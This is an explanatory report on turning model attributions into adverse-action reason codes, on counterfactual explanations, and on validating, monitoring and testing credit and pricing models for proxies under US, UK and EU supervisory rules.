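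Lenders usually choose their reasons from a fixed list of reason codes, short statements that each correspond to one or more features. To turn an attribution into reason codes, a lender chooses a baseline, groups related features, drops those that helped the applicant and ranks the rest.

The reasons explain why the applicant's score differs from a baseline, so they depend on which baseline is used. The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two examples but requires neither: the average applicant at or slightly above the passing score, and the average of all applicants. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) also considers the median of each feature and the nearest application that the model would approve. Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the cut-off, because the notice has to explain why the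 lender refused the application instead of approving it.

An example by Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, shows the effect of a distant baseline. They simulated 50,000 card customers with ten features and set the cut-off at a default probability of 25%. They compared a refused applicant at 29.4% with a reference profile at 1.6%. The gap is 3.24 in log-odds, but only 0.22 of it lies above the cut-off. The other 93% is the difference between the very safe reference profile and an applicant who would barely be accepted.

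The choice of which passing applicants to use for comparison also matters. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each simulated refusal first with 50 randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. A lender should therefore choose a baseline before it sees the reasons, because otherwise it could pick one that produces the reasons it prefers.

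Grouping related features prevents a notice from listing one problem as several reasons. For a second refused applicant in Nair and colleagues' data, the four largest contributions were accounts 30 days past due (31.3% of the gap), the total amount past due (28.9%), credit age (26.5%) and accounts 60 days past due (16.6%). Three of the four reasons would have been about late payments. When Nair and colleagues combined these three features, late payments accounted for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%. The shares total more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in her favour.

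The lender should calculate the attribution for the whole group of features, because adding up the features' separate values generally gives a different result. Sudjianto and Burakov also warn that a group's value doesn't show which of its features to name. If revolving credit counts against an applicant, the reason could be a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would want to know which.

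The lender then drops the groups with negative values, since a feature that helped the applicant can't be a reason for the refusal. But a positive value can still produce a misleading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov's borrower with the recent serious delinquency has a 294-month-old credit file, while the random near-passing applicants average 81 months. Against that baseline, the age of her file is the second-largest reason for her refusal. If the lender printed "length of credit history", she could probably conclude that more than 24 years is too short.

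Sudjianto and Burakov built this effect into their simulated risk formula, so the example doesn't show how common such reasons are. Nair and colleagues would prevent it by constraining the model so that risk never rises with credit age. In their simulation, a neural network with such constraints ranked borrowers at least as well as an unconstrained one (area under the ROC curve of 0.797 versus 0.787).

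In the credit model, all three features count against the refused applicant with the original baseline. The notice could list them in order of their SHAP values.

| Feature | SHAP value | Possible statement |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 1.4 | Proportion of card limits in use |
| Missed payments | 1.0 | Missed payment on a credit account |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | Debts in relation to income |

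If the lender gave only two reasons, it would leave out the debt ratio, even though resetting it lowers the log-odds more than clearing the missed payment does. Shanklin and colleagues give a starker example. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP gives credit history and utilisation 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4.

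Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If the same penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither seems to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the US rules don't settle how to rank factors that act together. A lender can sometimes avoid the problem by listing every factor that counted against the applicant, as it could for the three in the credit model.

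### Why a reason is not advice

Suppose the lender approves applications with log-odds of default of −1.5 or lower, a probability of at most 18.2%. The refused applicant reads the notice and wants to know what to do.

| Change to the application | Log-odds | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | Refuse |
| Missed payment cleared | −1.0 | 26.9% | Refuse |
| Utilisation cut to 0.525 | −1.5 | 18.2% | Approve |
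| Debt ratio cut to 0.225 | −1.5 | 18.2% | Approve |
| Missed payment cleared and utilisation cut to 0.775 | −1.5 | 18.2% | Approve |

SHAP ranks the missed payment second, but clearing it would not get the loan approved. Reducing the debt ratio, which SHAP ranks third, would be enough. The notice can still be accurate, because the missed payment raised the applicant's score.

The approved rows of the table are counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to an application that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Their method looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

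λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + D(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output, D is the distance from the actual application x, and a larger λ makes reaching the desired output more important. They suggest measuring distance by adding up the changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people.

The distance measure affects the advice. Cutting utilisation to 0.525 and cutting the debt ratio to 0.225 are both changes of 0.375. If utilisation typically varies by 0.25 and the debt ratio by 0.1, dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 1.5 and 3.75, so the advice would be to reduce utilisation.

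The effort can differ even more. Suppose the applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and has a card limit of 4,000 euros, and the debt ratio is his monthly loan instalments divided by his income. He could reach the required utilisation with a single payment of 1,500 euros, but to reach the required debt ratio he would have to cut his monthly instalments by 1,125 euros.

If he borrowed the 1,500 euros and repaid it at 45 euros a month, his debt ratio would rise to 0.615. His log-odds would be −1.44, and the lender would still refuse him. A counterfactual explanation that changes one feature and holds the others fixed can therefore mislead when features affect each other. Nair and colleagues suggest limiting the search to features that the applicant can change, and they point out that the decision boundary is itself an estimate. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time he reapplies,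 so it shouldn't present a counterfactual explanation as a promise of approval.

A loan rate or premium has no cut-off, so the lender can instead state how some realistic changes would affect the price. For example, cutting the refused applicant's utilisation from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers his default probability from 50% to 40.1%. If the lender loses 40% of the balance on a default, the part of the rate that covers expected losses falls by about 4 percentage points.

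### Repayment strain as a reason

The lender could also give "repayment strain" as a single reason instead of listing utilisation and the debt ratio separately. That would avoid splitting their joint effect, and the applicant would learn that his card use and other debts matter in combination.

But "repayment strain" alone may not be specific enough. Regulation B requires a specific description of the factors the lender actually scored, and "strain" is the lender's own term for a calculation, which the applicant can't check for errors in his credit file. A safer statement would give the concept as "card balances and other debts too high in combination" and add the two figures he can check, 90% of card limits in use and a debt ratio of 60%.

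The lender doesn't need to find a strain unit in the network to write this statement, because the US rules require it to give the factors behind the decision, not to name the network's internal units.

Evidence about internal concepts matters more when a model reads letters or transaction records, because individual words or payments are seldom sensible reasons for a decision. If a concept bottleneck model estimates "falling income" from a letter, the lender could give that as a reason and mention the sentence about reduced working hours. The lender would first have to check for leakage, where the concept estimate carries other information that affects the decision, because the stated reason would then be incomplete.

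A broad concept can also hide an unlawful reason. ECOA prohibits discrimination by marital status, so a lender that refused recently divorced applicants for an "unstable household" could conceal discrimination that the notice should help expose.

### What applicants understand

An accurate notice can still fail if applicants misread it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested explanations of AI-assisted credit decisions in an online experiment with consumers. The type of explanation affected how well participants judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the kind of error they had to spot. An explanation that helps people find one kind of mistake may therefore not help them find others.

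Lenders could test their own notices in the same way, by showing people the refused applicant's notice and asking which entries in his credit file he should check, and whether clearing the missed payment would get the loan approved. People who answer yes to the second question have misread the reason for the refusal as advice on how to get approved. Asking them whether the notice was clear would not reveal that mistake.

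Language models could turn reason codes into more natural letters, but they would have to preserve the reasons accurately. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 500 LendingClub loans. The credit models were a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, each with 24 features. When given the ranking of features, the language models copied it correctly in all but one of 3,000 outputs. The one error changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months", which would be a false statement in a notice. A program could catch such an error by comparing each name with the list of features.

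The language models did much worse when they had to work out the main reasons themselves. Their prompts included the applicant's features, the predicted default probability and the loan's actual outcome, which a lender wouldn't know when deciding. On average, between 6% and 23% of the four features they chose were among the credit model's top four. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give about 17%, and three of the six averages were below that. With two worked examples in the prompt, the averages rose to between 18% and 52%.

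Geng and colleagues ranked the logistic regression model's features by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value, which may explain some of the poor results for that model. Unless they centred the features first, this method uses an all-zeros baseline, which can give a large contribution to a feature on which the applicant is typical. They avoided this problem for XGBoost by using SHAP values, but the language models still matched no more than 38% of the top four features on average.

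Geng and colleagues didn't show their results to any applicants. Their language models also returned only ranked lists, so the study didn't test whether the models can write accurate letters. In Pratama and Tseng's audit, Phi-2 failed to write accurate letters even when given the correct attributions. For now, a lender that uses a language model for its notices should let the attribution software choose the reasons and check every letter against those reasons before sending it.

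## Choosing the evidence for a validation report

A validation report has to justify a whole model, including decisions it has not made yet, whereas a refusal notice explains only one decision. The report's author therefore needs evidence about accuracy, faults and change over time, as well as the reasons for individual decisions. Supervisors mostly leave the choice of tests to the lender.

### What supervisors expect

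In the United States, the main text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided validators since 2011. Under SR 26-2, a validator examines a model's conceptual soundness (its design, assumptions and data), compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitors it as products, customers and markets change.

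Explanation methods belong under conceptual soundness. A validator can check the theory behind a regression equation, but for other models the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with another model may be more practical. They don't recommend a particular measure, and the guidance does not set an enforceable standard. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

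SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or that act with some independence. Most of the evidence for concept-level methods comes from generative language models, which the guidance therefore doesn't cover. Boosted trees are in scope, and a language model that only turns a letter into a risk indicator seems to be too. Gemma, the model in the Bank of England researchers' mortgage study, is harder to classify because it is a generative model but the software limited it to two answers.

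National banks now have some indication of how examiners will treat such systems. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin whose title is the US government's new term for AI, with a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's illustrative risk ratings depend partly on whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. Real-time credit decisions fall into the most critical of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting into the second. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary between runs or whose vendor changes it. The framework creates no new requirements, and Greenberg Traurig's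 *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Regulators may say more about AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The agencies were still planning the request in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, although examiners had already begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending. The request does not seem to have appeared by late November. The FDIC did publish its own request, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting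 AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI.

British and European supervisors are more explicit about explainability. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers banks with permission to calculate capital requirements from their own models. When these banks rate an AI model's complexity, they may consider how interpretable the model is and whether its data or design could introduce bias. In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The ECB expects banks to show that a model's complexity is justified by what it adds, and to make sure the people responsible for the model understand it. The guide covers models for capital requirements, though banks often use related models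 to grant loans.

Neither text treats SHAP or any other method as sufficient. In *Managing Explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, warn that common explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk credit and insurance models will also require documentation, accuracy, robustness and human oversight from 2 December 2027.

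The AI Act doesn't class car and home insurance as high-risk. The closest European text for them is an August 2025 opinion in which the insurance authority EIOPA advises insurers to match explanations to their audience and to add other safeguards when they can't fully explain a model. In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and about half have adopted a 2023 model bulletin on how insurers should govern and test their AI systems. Colorado has required life insurers to do so since 2023 and extended its rules to private car and health insurance in 2025. New York told insurers in 2024 to check whether external data or AI systems act as proxies for protected characteristics.

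### Sensible inputs and errors in the data

Attributions quickly list what a model relies on. In *Integrating traditional and non-traditional model risk frameworks in credit scoring* (2024), du Toit, Schutte and Raubenheimer propose adding Shapley values to the usual validation tests, which already include a check on whether the model's variables make intuitive sense. The usual summary averages each feature's absolute SHAP values, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers risk. Suppose recent credit enquiries add 0.5 to the log-odds of half the applicants and subtract 0.5 from the rest. The average absolute value is 0.5, the same as if enquiries added 0.5 for everyone. The signed average, which is zero here, distinguishes the two cases, but the validator also needs a breakdown showing which applicants get the negative values.

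A sensitivity test then checks whether more credit enquiries raise or lower the predicted risk. The validator takes 1,000 past applications, raises the number of enquiries in each, reruns the model and counts how many scores improve. If the lender has constrained the model so that enquiries can only raise risk, the count should be zero. Concept-level tests can show whether the model combines its inputs sensibly. For a tree model, such a test may be just a comparison of two applicants with equal financial strain but different card use and debts.

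A model can rely on plausible inputs and still have learned an error in the data. Suppose a credit file records how many phone numbers each borrower has, and the collections team adds a second number when a borrower stops paying. The developer extracts the file after the defaults, so 80% of defaulters have two numbers, compared with 10% of other borrowers. At the time of application, the figure was 10% for both groups. The model learns to add ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 to the log-odds of default when a borrower has two numbers and to subtract 1.50 when a borrower has one.

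| Applicant whose other features imply a 10% risk | Log-odds | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two phone numbers at application | −0.12 | 47% |
| One phone number at application | −3.70 | 2.4% |

An accuracy test on randomly withheld records wouldn't reveal the fault, because those records contain the same error. The phone feature alone ranks borrowers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 in the withheld records, but 0.5 in records as they stood on the day of application. An attribution would probably rank the feature near the top and prompt someone to ask why phone numbers matter so much. The validator would still have to find out where the field's values came from, since a large contribution may be legitimate.

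A language model could learn a similar error from letters. If one broker's clients default more often and the broker uses a standard template, the model may respond to the template. A sparse autoencoder might find a unit that is active on those letters. The validator can then put the same facts into a different template and check whether the score changes. This tests the suspicion without relying on the unit's label.

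### Behaviour outside the training range

Suppose the lender trained its models on applicants whose card utilisation never exceeded 1, and then receives an application from someone over his limit, with u = 1.3, d = 0.6 and one missed payment. A network that computes the credit model's formula continues along the same slope. Boosted trees that match the formula within the training range give him the same score as an otherwise identical applicant at the limit, because they have no splits above u = 1.

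| Model | Strain it responds to | Log-odds | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.9 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Boosted trees | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |

Neither model's answer is based on evidence. TreeSHAP doesn't reveal this, because its values for a utilisation of 1.3 are identical to those for 1.0. They add up correctly and look as reasonable as any others.

The error can be larger when a model predicts the logarithm of the price. For example, a neural pricing model trained on customers who drive up to 30,000 kilometres a year might learn that each extra 1,000 kilometres adds 0.02 to the logarithm of the premium. If it extrapolates this trend, a customer who drives 60,000 kilometres would pay e^0.6 ≈ 1.82 times the premium at 30,000 kilometres. The insurer could cap the multiplier or refer such cases to an underwriter.

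Simple tests are the most useful here. The validator can run the model at extreme but possible values, count how many live applications fall outside each feature's range in the training data, and compare the scores with those of a simpler model. Unusual combinations need a separate check, because a utilisation of 0.95 and a savings balance of 200,000 euros may each be common but hardly ever occur together. For example, the validator can measure how far each new application is from the most similar training cases.

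For text, the validator can measure that distance in a hidden layer of the network instead. A letter in a language rare in training, or in an unfamiliar style, may have a representation far from those of all the training letters. A large distance shows that the case is unfamiliar, but the score could still be right. The measure misses a new kind of letter if the network represents it much like the training letters.

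### Monitoring drift with attributions

Lenders often monitor inputs with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i),

where q_i is the share of applicants in band i when the lender built the model and p_i is the share now. By convention, a value above 0.25 indicates a large shift. The index doesn't show whether the shift affects any decisions. Suppose all applicants have a debt ratio of 0.3 and no missed payments, and that half once had a utilisation of 0.3 and half 0.6. If 80% now have a utilisation of 0.6, the index is 0.42. But every applicant's strain is still zero, so no score or SHAP value has changed.

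Attribution monitoring tracks the average SHAP value of each feature over time, usually along with its average absolute value. Changes like the one above that don't affect the model's output don't show up, so the validator doesn't have to investigate them. However, the monitoring can identify the wrong feature. Suppose another group has a debt ratio of 0.6 and its utilisation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Strain rises from 0 to 0.1, which raises the log-odds by 0.4. With the original baseline applicant, the SHAP values of utilisation and the debt ratio each rise by 0.2. The monitoring would therefore show drift in the debt ratio, although nobody's debt ratio has changed. The validator should read the attributions alongside the input distributions and use the same background data each month.

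SHAP values for a fixed model and background depend only on the inputs, so they can't show that the relation between inputs and defaults has changed. If a recession raises the default rate to 15% among applicants the model scored at 10%, their files and attributions may look the same as before. The lender can detect the error only from outcomes, which may take a year to arrive. Early arrears give a quicker but less reliable indication.

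Once outcomes are known, attributions can help locate the source of a model's errors. Lundberg and colleagues (2020) attributed a model's error on each case, rather than its output, to the input features. They tested this on a hospital model that predicted how long procedures would take, after deliberately swapping the codes of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was hardly visible in the overall error, but the part of the error attributed to the room's code rose clearly. A lender could use the same method to find a data feed that has started sending wrong values for one feature.

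Concepts may make drift easier to describe. If the share of letters in which a probe detects falling income rises from 12% to 18%, a credit committee can see what has changed. Staff should read a sample of the letters to confirm the change, because the probe may be responding to new wording instead. The lender also has to refit the probe whenever a vendor updates the language model, since the direction the probe learned may have no meaning in the new network.

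### Correcting a fault

An attribution can identify the phone number as a fault, but removing its contribution doesn't correct the model. Suppose the lender sets the field to "one number" for everyone and leaves the rest unchanged. The feature no longer affects how applicants rank, but it subtracts 1.50 from everyone's log-odds, so an applicant whose true risk is 10% is scored at 2.4%. The lender needs to retrain the model without the feature, or at least recalibrate it.

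After retraining, the validator should check whether a related feature, such as the date of the customer's last phone call, now causes the same error. Attributions help find such a feature, and accuracy on records from the day of application shows whether the correction worked.

Intervening inside a neural network can help diagnose the fault before retraining. If ablating a unit for the broker's template removes the difference in output between two letters with the same facts, the lender has good evidence of where the fault lies. Making the ablation permanent is riskier, because the unit may have other functions and the network may also store the template elsewhere. A concept bottleneck is easier to correct if its concepts don't leak. SR 26-2 leaves the remedy to the bank and mentions adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment.

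### Evidence for three models

The following table compares the contribution of each kind of evidence.

| Question | Attributions | Concept-level tests | Performance and sensitivity tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on sensible inputs? | List what moves the score, and for whom | Show whether inputs form a quantity that experts recognise | Show whether the score moves in the right direction |
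| Has it learned a data error? | Reveal implausibly large contributions | Suggest templates or sources that the model may recognise | Measure accuracy on correctly recorded data |
| How will it behave outside its training range? | Contribute little | Flag unfamiliar internal representations | Show the output at extreme values and combinations |
| Has it drifted? | Separate input changes that affect scores from those that don't | Track how often a concept appears | Compare predictions with outcomes |
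| Can the lender correct a fault? | Show whether a feature still contributes | Locate the fault and test a change | Confirm the correction and look for side effects |

A validation plan for a particular model will not need every cell. This is a possible plan for three common cases.

| Question | Tree-based credit model | Neural pricing model | Language model that reads applications |
|---|---|---|---|
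| Sensible inputs | Interventional TreeSHAP with fixed background data; direction tests on past applications | Integrated gradients on the logarithm of the price; price curves for each feature | Pairs of letters that differ in one fact; probes and ablation for a few important concepts |
| Data errors | Review of the largest contributions; test on records from the day of application | Predicted and actual claims by source of business | The same facts in different templates; autoencoder search for unexpected patterns |
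| Training range | Scores beyond the last splits; count of unusual applications | Prices at extreme values; cap or referral | Rare languages, very short letters and hostile instructions; distance in a hidden layer |
| Drift | Stability index, attribution averages and later defaults | Claims against predictions each quarter; attribution averages | Fixed set of test letters after every update; concept frequencies; later defaults |
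| Correction | Retrain or constrain, then repeat the tests | Retrain or constrain; use ablation only for diagnosis | Change the prompt, data or model, then rerun all test letters |

The validator can leave out probes and internal interventions for the tree-based model, because that model has no hidden layer to test. The report should give this reason so that nobody mistakes the omission for unfinished work. Concept-level tests can contribute most to validating the language model, since individual words explain little, but the pairs of letters should still come first. The pairs test the whole system as the lender uses it and don't depend on finding the right direction in a hidden layer. If they show that an irrelevant fact changes decisions, that result still stands even when an attribution or probe looks reassuring.

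A validator may have access only to the outputs of a model bought from a vendor. That rules out integrated gradients and tests of the model's internals, but the validator can still use KernelSHAP, LIME and all of the performance and sensitivity tests. Under SR 26-2, banks are still expected to understand and monitor such models.

### How a proxy can escape an attribution

A postcode that stands in for ethnicity may appear near the top of an attribution, where a validator can question it. A proxy made up of many features is harder to spot. Suppose a credit model uses ten spending categories that are independent and normally distributed within each of two ethnic groups, and average spending in each category differs by half a standard deviation between the groups. A classifier that predicts ethnicity from one category has an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, but one that uses all ten reaches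 0.87.

Suppose the credit model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each standard deviation of spending in a category. The average contribution of any one category differs between the groups by only 0.05, while a single missed payment adds 1. The ten categories would all rank near the bottom, but together they raise one group's average log-odds by 0.5, which multiplies its odds of default by 1.65.

SHAP can measure this effect if the validator knows which group each applicant belongs to. Because SHAP values add up to the score, the gap between the groups' average scores equals the sum of the gaps in their average SHAP values. The validator should therefore compare the groups feature by feature, then add up the gaps for related features. The sum doesn't show whether the gap reflects a real difference in default risk.

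### Testing inputs and internal representations

To test the inputs, the validator trains a classifier to predict the protected characteristic from the credit model's features and measures its accuracy on new cases. This requires data on the characteristic. US mortgage lenders collect ethnicity and race by law, but Regulation B generally prohibits other lenders from asking. Many therefore estimate them from surnames and addresses, by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with a given surname are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as anyone else to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is

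0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%.

These estimates can make the result circular. If the credit model uses the applicant's postcode, a classifier can predict the estimated ethnicity partly because the estimate came from the address. The validator should repeat the test without geographical features, or on a sample of people who volunteered their ethnicity.

To test a neural network, the validator trains a probe on a hidden layer, with the usual controls, and compares its score with that of the classifier that uses the inputs. The hidden layer can't contain more information about ethnicity than the inputs do. If the classifier scores 0.87 and the probe 0.60, the network has discarded much of the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If both score 0.87, the network has kept the information, but its decision may not depend on it. The mortgage study found such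 a model, which approved applicants with Black and White names at nearly equal rates but represented the two groups internally in clearly different ways.

A further experiment tests whether the network uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) remove a property's directions from the representation until a linear probe can no longer read the property, then measure how much the model's predictions change. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it changed the predictions, as with the two cancelling postcode units. For a model that reads letters, the validator should also change names and other clues in the text itself, since an internal change may affect the model in a way that no real letter would.

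A model may give weight to a feature partly because the feature is correlated with a protected characteristic. Pope and Sydnor (2011) offer a way to separate that part of the weight from the feature's own predictive value. Suppose a shopping habit raises the probability of default by 1 percentage point among otherwise similar people, and membership of a protected group that has suffered more job losses raises it by 4 points. The group makes up 70% of people with the habit and 20% of those without it. A linear model that omits group membership gives the habit an effect of 1 + 4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 3 points, two thirds of which comes from the habit's correlation with group membership. Including group membership when fitting the model reduces the habit's weight to 1. Pope and Sydnor then make predictions with this reduced weight and set the group variable to its average value for everyone.

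| Test | A positive result proves that | It doesn't prove that |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the trait from the features | The file contains information about the trait | The model uses it |
| Predict the trait from a hidden layer | The network has kept the information | The score depends on it |
| Change the information and rerun the model | The score responds to it | The response is unrelated to real risk |
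| Refit the model with the trait included | Part of a feature's weight stood in for the trait | Anyone intended this |

A lender should take legal advice before using a protected characteristic to refit a model, even for a test. A negative result in the first two rows is inconclusive, because a more flexible classifier might succeed.

### What the law asks about a proxy

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. A neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend the harm, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet by less harmful means. The CFPB removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026. Its official interpretation, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement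 Standards*, now covers neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

None of the four tests in the table can prove intent. Under the new wording, the more relevant evidence is the record of why the developer added a feature, what the lender knew about it and why the lender kept it. If a lender finds a proxy and keeps it without recording a business reason, intent could be easier to allege, though the courts have not settled how the wording applies to such cases.

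US lenders still have reason to test for effects. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages and other housing-related credit. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the CFPB's rule change, says this holds despite a federal proposal in January 2026 to repeal the housing department's disparate-impact regulation. Several states also allow such claims. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Greenberg Traurig adds that borrowers can still argue in court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, because since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The European Union's ban on indirect discrimination by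 ethnicity or sex also covers services such as credit.

The rule may not survive, because the plaintiffs in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* have asked the federal court in Washington to annul it. They argue that it conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB did not respond adequately to public comments, and that the bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue it. According to NCLC, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

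An effects test also raises the question of whether the lender could have used a less discriminatory model. The best-known tests of explanation tools for this purpose are now several years old. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022 by the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, evaluated tools from seven companies and open-source methods including SHAP and LIME on consumer lending models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably found features that drove the models' predictions, but none was best at every task, and the results depended on how the analyst used the tools.

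Knowing which features contributed to a disparity didn't make it easy to reduce. Dropping the features most closely linked to protected groups did little for fairness and could make predictions worse, as one would expect if many other features carry the same information. Automated searches that trained many alternative models worked better, finding some with smaller disparities and little loss of accuracy. The tools and models have changed since then, so a lender can't assume the same figures for its own portfolio. It can still run the same comparison by training several alternatives and recording the accuracy and approval rates of each.
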